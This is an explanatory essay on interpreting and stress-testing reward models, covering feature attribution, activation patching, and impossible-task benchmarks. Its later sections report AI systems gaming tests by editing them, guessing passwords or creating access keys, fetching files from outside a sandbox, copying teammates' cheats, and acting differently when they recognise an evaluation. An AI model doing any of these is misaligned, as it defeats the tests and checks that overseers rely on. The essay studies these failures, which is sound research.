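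The sum runs over the M! orders of the M features. S is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. A network needs a complete input, so v(S) depends on how the method fills in the missing features.

In the grid with one goal block, for example, the agent hides the block by standing on it, so "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" are always both true or both false. Suppose they are true in half of all images, and a simplified network outputs 1 if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. An image of the agent on the goal scores 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

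- **Independent filling** draws the missing feature at random, whatever the known one is. Knowing only that the agent is on the goal leaves the expected score at 0.5, while knowing only that no goal is visible raises it to 1. Visibility therefore gets the full 0.5 and the agent's position gets 0.
- **Conditional filling** draws the missing feature only from images that match the known one. Each feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected score to 1. Each gets 0.25.

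Half of the independently filled images are impossible, showing either the agent on the goal with a goal still visible or the agent elsewhere in an empty grid. The empty grid exposed the network's shortcut, so independent filling exposes it too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), independent filling measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take another value, while conditional filling measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. The two results agree only when the features are independent of each other.

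### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the purpose should determine the choice between independent filling, which is true to the model, and conditional filling, which is true to the data.

To illustrate explaining the model itself, they use a lending example. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the rankings came from independent filling than from conditional filling, because conditional filling gives some credit to features the model ignores, and changing those doesn't affect the prediction. In a separate test on predicting deaths, conditional filling gave credit to body mass index even though the model never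 received it as an input.

Their example of explaining the data is a search for genes that affect a drug response. They simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, then fitted a model that uses as few genes as possible. This kind of model picks a few genes from each correlated group and ignores the rest. Conditional filling spread the credit across each group and identified more of the 40 true genes.

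Developers who inspect a reward model are usually closer to the lender, since they want to know what their particular model rewards. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, found serious problems with independent filling. It can produce inputs outside the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie, and a network's behaviour there is largely uncontrolled.

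In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but independent filling now gave sex a Shapley value of zero. The network could presumably infer much of the same information from other features. Conditional filling gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on independent filling would have concluded that the dependence on sex was gone, even though the decisions had hardly changed.

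In the grid example, the same property is a weakness. A second network that checks whether the agent is on the goal gives the same score as the first on every image the grid can produce. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 for both networks, so it cannot distinguish the first network's shortcut from the second's correct rule. This is a problem for a developer who expects new kinds of grid, though an auditor concerned with today's applicants can accept it.

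Independent filling can also explain ordinary cases wrongly. Frye and colleagues built a detector for unusual records. Each record had 20 readings, which normally agree, but in unusual records the first five contradict the rest. A correct explanation should therefore give the five largest values to those five readings. Because independent filling mixed readings from different records, it created new contradictions and failed to do this for a quarter of the records when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level.

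Independent filling remains common. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for explaining decision trees, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every missing feature separately, which breaks even more of the correlations in the data. People may therefore find an explanation clear even when it rests on cases that cannot occur.

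Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in features as independent filling does, then discards any input outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

do(X_S = x_S) means the researcher sets the features in S to their actual values instead of observing them. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can supply Z.

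ManifoldShap's result depends heavily on which inputs Z includes. If Z contains only the possible grid images, ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, as conditional filling does. If a drawing fault makes the two features disagree in 2% of images, half of them in each direction, and Z includes those images, ManifoldShap gives visibility 0.5 and position 0, while the conditional-filling values barely change, to 0.26 and 0.24. ManifoldShap avoids inputs that the network was never meant to handle, but someone has to decide which inputs those are.

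### Combining two internal states

Researchers can also look for explanations inside the network, for example with activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. If copying a component's activation from the run on a rejected answer into the run on the preferred answer lowers the preferred answer's score, that component seems to matter for the preference.

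Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that patching part of one natural activation into another can produce an activation outside the natural set. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside the disc, about 0.91 from the centre. A patch that takes the first number from the first point and the second number from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc, about 1.27 from the centre.

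Some patches stay inside the set. Combining (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) in the same way gives (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. But by the general theorem, patches always stay inside only if every combination of the individual numbers' natural values is natural. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The proof builds any such combination by patching in one number at a time, so if no patch leaves the set, the finished combination is in it too. Patching therefore has the same difficulty as independent filling, because both assume that parts can vary separately.

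Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few learned features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of a state to copy

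All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. The measurements compare whole collections of activations, so they do not show what share of individual patches diverged. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method.

### When an unnatural state misleads

One of their examples works as a tiny reward model. Its last layer receives four numbers and calculates

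r = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and the score is the average of h₃ and h₄. A good answer produces (1, 1, 1, 1) and scores 1. A bad answer produces (3, 3, −1, −1) and scores −1.

Copying only h₂ from the bad answer into the good one gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which scores −1, exactly the bad answer's score. The patch works only because it breaks the cancellation, since h₂ never affects the score of a natural input. A researcher who saw the matching scores might wrongly conclude that the model uses h₂ to score quality. Grant and colleagues call such divergence *pernicious*. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but they construct another circuit in which an unnatural state activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), described a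 similar illusion.

Other divergence is harmless. The state (2, 1, −1, 1) never occurs naturally, because h₁ and h₂ differ, but it scores 1 like the good answer. It would not mislead anyone about the final score, though it could mislead someone studying h₁ alone. A change that is harmless with one prompt can also alter the output with another, and nobody can test every prompt.

One way to check a patch is to move the altered state to the nearest natural one and see whether the effect remains. The nearest natural state to (1, 3, 1, 1) is (2, 2, 1, 1), which scores 1, so the effect disappears. Real networks have no simple rule like h₁ = h₂ for identifying natural states, but *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards natural ones.

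Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty while DAS learns which part to copy. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the divergence measure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignment transferred better to new classes. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

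### Can researchers detect the misleading cases?

Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unnatural states. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked such a patch as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading patches were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, possibly because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway.

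A better test forced every unit in the later layers to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. It was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified models, a test found that at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on out-of-range activity. In models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of the out-of-range cases but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. Since the test missed nearly all the in-range cases, standard patches could depend on unusual combinations of in-range activity much more often than 0.8% of the time.

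Methods that search for an effective patch carry a greater risk. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the he-or-she task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they also barred DAS from the part of the state that carried the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still came from the out-of-range pathways.

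In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of copying part of a state with the effect of copying all of it, which can expose some of these cases. Suppose the bad answer in the tiny reward model produces (5, 5, −1, −1). Copying its whole state into the good answer lowers the score by 2, but copying only h₂ lowers it by 4. Copying only h₁ raises it by 4, and copying only the last two numbers lowers it by 2. These separate effects add up to the effect of the whole, and Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds approximately in real networks too. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

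In a small language model that judged film reviews, patching one direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across the experiments, most of this excess disappeared when only the training objective changed, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of the whole state instead of producing the largest possible effect. A larger effect from a learned patch is therefore not better evidence that the network uses the patched direction.

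### Opening up a reward model

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts these tools to reward models. Most interpretability software assumes that a network outputs probabilities for the next token, while a reward model usually ends with a single formula,

r = w · h + b

where h is the final activation at the last token. That activation is a sum of contributions from every layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, and MLP component, which processes each token separately. The library can therefore divide the score into one term per component, a method called attribution. It can also patch a component from the rejected answer into the preferred one and measure the change in score.

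Nadaf applied the *reward-lens* library to two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers. Attribution ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category. For one pair about helpfulness in Skywork, attribution gave the last MLP 5.60 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31 points. Over three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two methods was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The library's download page includes a warning not to treat attribution as a guide to causes.

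Nadaf suggests that other paths compensate for changes to a late component. This cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component could compensate for it. A better explanation may be that the patcher copies activations position by position, only up to the length of the shorter answer. If the rejected answer is shorter, the patch never reaches the last token of the preferred one, and changing the last MLP at earlier tokens cannot affect the score.

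The same procedure may exaggerate the effect of the first MLP. It combines that MLP's output for one word with the network's representation of a different word, which ordinary text would not do. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers in this category was 6.4 points. If this pair was typical, swapping one component moved the score almost five times as far as swapping the whole answer would have. An effect that large is a reason to suspect the patch, by Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison.

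The library includes a check for unnatural patches, based on work by Grant and colleagues. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags any patched activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This is the distance from the average in standard units, adjusted for correlations. The check labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original gap between the answers, and pernicious otherwise. If more than 30% of components are pernicious, the library marks the whole run as unreliable.

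Both thresholds have problems. About 5% of natural values lie more than 2 standard units from the average when an activation is one number, and about 14% do when it is two numbers. Skywork's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a typical natural distance is √4096 = 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag practically every activation, natural or not. The 10% rule is weak because patching a component that the model really uses also has a large effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance scored from about 0.3 to 0.8 at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Nadaf reports no results from the check on either reward model, so there is no evidence yet that it separates good explanations from bad ones.

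Another of Nadaf's experiments added a "concept direction" to Skywork's activations. Adding the direction for agreement raised the score linearly, by 1.00 per unit. By default the library adds the direction at the final layer, where the score is a linear function of the activations, so the result follows from the angle between the direction and w. The ratio of measured slope to reported alignment is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, as the formula predicts. The experiment correctly describes the last step of the calculation, but it does not show that any answer would move the activations in that direction.

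### Which claims survive?

As with the hand-drawn grids, an impossible activation can still support a claim about what a function computes, such as the claim that the state (1, 3, 1, 1) scores −1. Such facts can matter later because Grant and colleagues define natural activations by a dataset, so a state outside the natural set may be possible even though nothing in the dataset produces it. Unusual text, such as the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, might produce that state and switch on a pathway that ordinary answers never use.

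A claim about what the model computes in use must rest on natural states, or on evidence that the unnatural part made no difference. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers such evidence. The researchers altered activations at one token in Gemma 3 and changed the confidence the model expressed in words. The altered activations had between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, within the range of natural variation. Altering activations at the next token moved them about as far but had a very different effect on confidence. General disruption therefore cannot explain the result, although an unusual combination of normal values still might.

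The cause of a particular score is harder to establish, even if every state is natural. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a patch's measured effect includes interactions with other components. Suppose part of a score is the product of one activation for correctness and another for politeness, and both are 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one. Patching either activation in the preferred answer with its value from the rejected one lowers the score by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, although the answers differ by only 1. If the preferred answer had been rude, with a politeness of 0, patching correctness would have changed nothing. Interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. If both activations were 0.5 for the rejected answer, the two effects would add up to 1 for a difference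 of 0.75, an excess of only 0.25.

"Correctness caused the score" can therefore be true compared with a polite but wrong answer and false compared with a rude one, so a causal explanation has to specify the alternative. Researchers can create that alternative by rewriting the answer, as He and colleagues do. The network then produces all of its own activations, but rewriting cannot show which of its components was responsible.

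Developers who only want to repair a reward model can accept weaker evidence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with a superficial feature of the answer, then changes that activity to estimate the scores two answers would get if they were equal in that feature. The altered activations may never occur naturally, but developers can still check whether the new scores agree better with people's judgements.

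## Does testing only on feasible inputs hide misalignment?

Drawing impossible grids and searching for gibberish take time that developers could spend on inputs a policy can actually produce. There is a simple argument for testing only on those:

1. If a learned reward equals the true reward on every reachable transition, every policy has the same return under both.
2. A reward model's misalignment matters only through the behaviour it leads to.
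3. Developers can therefore ignore its scores for impossible inputs.

### What the argument proves

The first premise is a theorem. If η(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of times a policy makes a transition, the gap between the policy's returns under the learned reward R̂ and the true reward R is

Σ η(s, a, s′) · [R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′)]

Every term is 0, because η is 0 for unreachable transitions and the bracket is 0 for reachable ones. This holds whatever scores R̂ assigns to the unreachable transitions.

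A similar result holds when R̂ has small errors. The values of η add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so if R̂ is never off by more than δ on a reachable transition, no policy's return is off by more than δ/(1 − γ). The best policy for R̂ then has a true return at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the optimum. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is at most 0.2.

The second premise is reasonable too. A reward model affects the world only if someone trains a policy with it, uses it to choose between actions, or relies on it to evaluate a system.

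The conclusion is less certain, because the theorem covers one environment with fixed dynamics, and developers can apply it only if they know which transitions are reachable. The theorem also requires agreement on *every* reachable transition, while a real test covers only a sample.

### When the world or the agent changes

A reward that fits one set of dynamics perfectly can be badly wrong under another, as in the corridor example when the door was open. Giving an agent a new tool is similar to changing the dynamics, because new actions make new transitions reachable.

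A more skilful agent doesn't make any new states reachable, because a state counts as reachable if any policy could lead to it, including policies that no existing agent could carry out. But testers often learn which states are reachable by watching the agents they have, so a better agent may reach states they had thought were unreachable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes such a surprise. Some training tasks had the model operate a computer through its screen, and a small fraction of these opened on a login page without supplying a password. The scoring favoured runs in which the model guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic had used older models to search its environments for loopholes before training, but those models could not find some of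 them. It later audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded hacking or left room for it.

### When testers misjudge what is possible

Testers can also be wrong about what today's agents can reach. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other files. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it sent code that fetched outside files during compilation. The partner later found in its records that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity. Still, a tester who listed the feasible transcripts beforehand would probably have left out any that contained those files.

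The argument for restriction also depends on all the reward model's inputs coming from the real environment. If a policy trains or plans in a world model, the world model's dynamics determine which states are reachable. In Shooter, the world model routinely produced the malformed explosion, which could never appear in the real game.

Developers could in principle fix all these problems by adding the transitions that a new tool or simulator makes reachable to the list of feasible inputs. The argument would then apply to the longer list.

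### A wrong answer as evidence of a wrong rule

Another reason to test impossible inputs holds even if the list of feasible ones is perfect. A reward model uses one function for all its scores, so the rule behind an error on an impossible input may also cause errors on feasible inputs that nobody has tested. Michaud and colleagues exposed such a rule with an empty grid, and it would be harmful in a world where an object could remove the goal.

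How much an error on an impossible input reveals depends on how often sound reward models make it too. Suppose 10 out of 100 reward models have a rule that will cause trouble on feasible inputs, and 9 of them fail a test on impossible inputs. If half of the 90 sound models also fail, there are 45 false alarms, and a model that fails has only a 17% chance of having a bad rule. If just 5% of the sound models fail, the chance is 67%. Passing the test lowers the chance of a bad rule from 10% to about 2% in the first case and 1% in the second.

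Randomly chosen probes will probably raise many false alarms, because a reward model can train a good policy and still give teleports absurd scores, as in the Bouncing Balls experiment.

A probe designed to test a particular guess, like the empty grid, should do better. But the rule the empty grid exposed was harmless in the world with two goals, so a failed probe is most useful for choosing which feasible inputs to test next.

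To measure how well tests on unrealistic inputs predict bad policies, researchers could score many learned reward models on such inputs, train a policy with each, and correlate the scores with the policies' true returns. Two existing results are relevant, though neither comes from such a study. In Skalse and colleagues' tests on random rewards, the EPIC metric, which counts impossible transitions, tracked regret less closely than STARC, which leaves them out. One reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey withstood artificial attacks but failed against a policy in training.

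False alarms take time to investigate, and they can also lead developers to discard a sound model or train it on corrections it didn't need. Bukharin and colleagues found that too many adversarial examples can make the final policy worse. If a failed probe only prompts a few more tests on feasible inputs, a false alarm does little harm, and even a fairly noisy probe may be worthwhile.

### Low average error can hide a large loss

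Feasible inputs can hide misalignment too if developers look only at the average error. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error on the training data guarantees a low regret. Let D be the distribution of state–action pairs in those data. They call D *safe*, for chosen limits ε and L, if the following holds for every possible reward model R̂. Whenever the average error

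E[|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|] / (max R − min R), with (s, a) drawn from D

is at most ε, any policy that is optimal for R̂ has a regret below L. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

Proposition 3.3 states that D is unsafe if there is a policy with two properties:

- Its regret under the true reward is at least L.
- D gives a total probability below ε to all the state–action pairs the policy ever visits.

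A reward model could be right everywhere except on the state-action pairs that a bad policy visits, and give those pairs more than the highest true reward. If the pairs are rare enough in the data, the average error stays within ε, even though the model makes the bad policy look best.

The corridor shows how small the error can be, even when every step is feasible. Suppose pushing against the wall in cell 1 makes up 1% of the training data, and a reward model gives it 0.09 instead of 0. If all its other scores are correct, its average error is 0.0009. But pushing against the wall forever has a learned return of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, while walking to the goal has a return of 0.81. An agent that maximizes learned return therefore never leaves cell 1, and its regret is 1.

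Fluri and colleagues also have a positive result. If D gives every state–action pair some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. Proposition 3.2 states that it is enough to have

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · (smallest probability in D) · L

In the corridor, if no state–action pair has a probability below 1%, an average error under 0.00057 rules out a regret of 1. This limit could not be much higher, because the same example allows a regret of 1 with any average error above 0.00081. In a realistic environment, the rarest pair might have a probability of one in a billion, and the permitted error would shrink in proportion.

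For some tasks, no training distribution is safe. Suppose a chatbot could write harmful answers in 100 styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. The styles do not overlap, so at least one makes up 1% of the data or less, however the developers collect it. If the limit on the reward model's error is ε = 0.01, the model could overrate that style and still meet the limit.

Theorem 6.1 extends the problem to language models trained on comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It applies if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. The penalty for switching to a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, and the theorem does not limit the score a reward model might give that answer.

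These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leave open how many real failures their theorems explain. But the theorems do show that low average error cannot replace agreement on every reachable transition, which the first premise of the argument for restriction requires.

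### Real failures that reward models miss

The problem occurs in practice with reward models for robots. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three of these models on videos of real robots. Human evaluators had scored the videos from 0 to 100. The paper measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator, so guessing would score 0.5.

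| Type of task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Turning objects and pouring | low to middle 0.6 range |
| Using tools | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The errors tended to favour the robot. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was meant to pour them onto, and two of the models kept raising their scores.

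Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because failures are expensive or dangerous to collect and researchers often filter them out. One of the three models, ReWind, did learn from artificial failures, which its developers made by shuffling or otherwise altering videos of successes. In a shuffled video, the robot and objects jump instantly between positions, so ReWind trained partly on impossible transitions, but it still overrated real failures. Tian and colleagues did not test a version of ReWind without the artificial failures, so they may have helped somewhat.

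Real failures helped more clearly when the researchers gave them as examples to a second model, which uses GPT-5 to score each frame. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

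Spilled nuts and knocked bowls are ordinary events that are rare in the data, so the larger gap for these models seems to be in feasible inputs. The study didn't include impossible inputs, so it doesn't compare the two directly. But developers who haven't yet tested for spills have little reason to test impossible events, such as teleports, first.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Researchers also test whole AI systems on impossible tasks. The inputs are still feasible, since anyone can ask for something that cannot be done. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks and changes the tests that check the code so that they contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. In another, two tests require different answers to the same question. The system is told to follow the instructions, so if its code passes every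 test, it must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that detects a particular test and returns the expected answer.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-wrong-answer tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, but on 2.9% of similar tasks built from short programming puzzles. The rates also changed with the instructions. The table shows the rates for the version with contradictory tests.

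| Change | System and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, software repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, software repairs | 49% | 12% |

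The loosest instructions told the system to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but in these tasks it can't do both. A high rate under those instructions may therefore reflect confusion about what the user wants. GPT-5's 54% rate under the strict instructions is harder to excuse, because they told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

Tasks meant to be impossible can also cause false alarms. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered software tasks and found that 8.8% of those with one wrong answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests could be passed with either the original repair or no change to the code. They removed these tasks, since an honest system could have passed them. They could not check the puzzles this way because the puzzles had no standard solutions.

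Newer systems still cheat on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that how often a system cheats alone can be a poor guide to how often it cheats in a team. Agents running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated in 7% of cases when each worked alone on a problem with a faulty test. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When single agents read one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted,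 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A shared record is a feasible input, so a developer who tested only single agents would have missed most of the cheating for the same reason that the robot reward models missed spills. Every problem contained a faulty test, so the experiments do not show how the agents would behave on tasks they could solve honestly.

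Anthropic's results suggest that models can behave very differently on the two kinds of task. When its models faced a login page and had no password, all of them looked for a way in every time, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks. But in a fixed set of older training environments, an automated check for misused passwords and keys never flagged Mythos 5.1. That check catches only clear cases, and those environments may rarely have included a locked login page. The model's behaviour at a login page therefore shows what it does when it has no honest way forward, but is weak evidence of how often it will misuse passwords in everyday work.

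### Could a system recognise the test?

Any evaluation can mislead if the system recognises it and acts differently. Impossible tasks may be especially easy to recognise as evaluations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that recognition depends on how plausible the task is, rather than on how realistic the scenario looks. A task with contradictory tests might seem implausible, although faulty tests and missing passwords are common in ordinary work.

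Feasible tests are also recognisable as tests. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar distinction inside all six open models they examined. Their real prompts were user chats and their test prompts came from benchmarks, so the probes may partly have detected differences in subject or style.

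At least 93.9% of each model's answers made no mention of being tested, and the probe's reading of a prompt hardly predicted which answers would mention it. Monitoring what a system writes will therefore miss most cases in which its activations distinguish a test from real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such mentions in its own tests, and warns that models may recognise a test without revealing it.

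The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This would happen if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but suppressing features can also push activations into unnatural states, which might themselves cause misbehaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. Both results could be correct if recognition affects behaviour without going through the written reasoning. According to *A Calibrated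 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into words to study transcripts flagged by its monitoring, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the activations represented the scenario as a fake test of whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. In others, they represented it as a test and the model behaved well. Flagged transcripts are not a representative sample, so they do not show which is more common.

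The cheating rate on impossible tasks may understate how often a system cheats in real use if the system behaves better when it recognises a test, or overstate it if the system treats an impossible task as a game. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

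More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make. Anthropic starts some of its audits from real internal sessions, but only sparingly, partly because a transcript one model produced is off-distribution for the next model.
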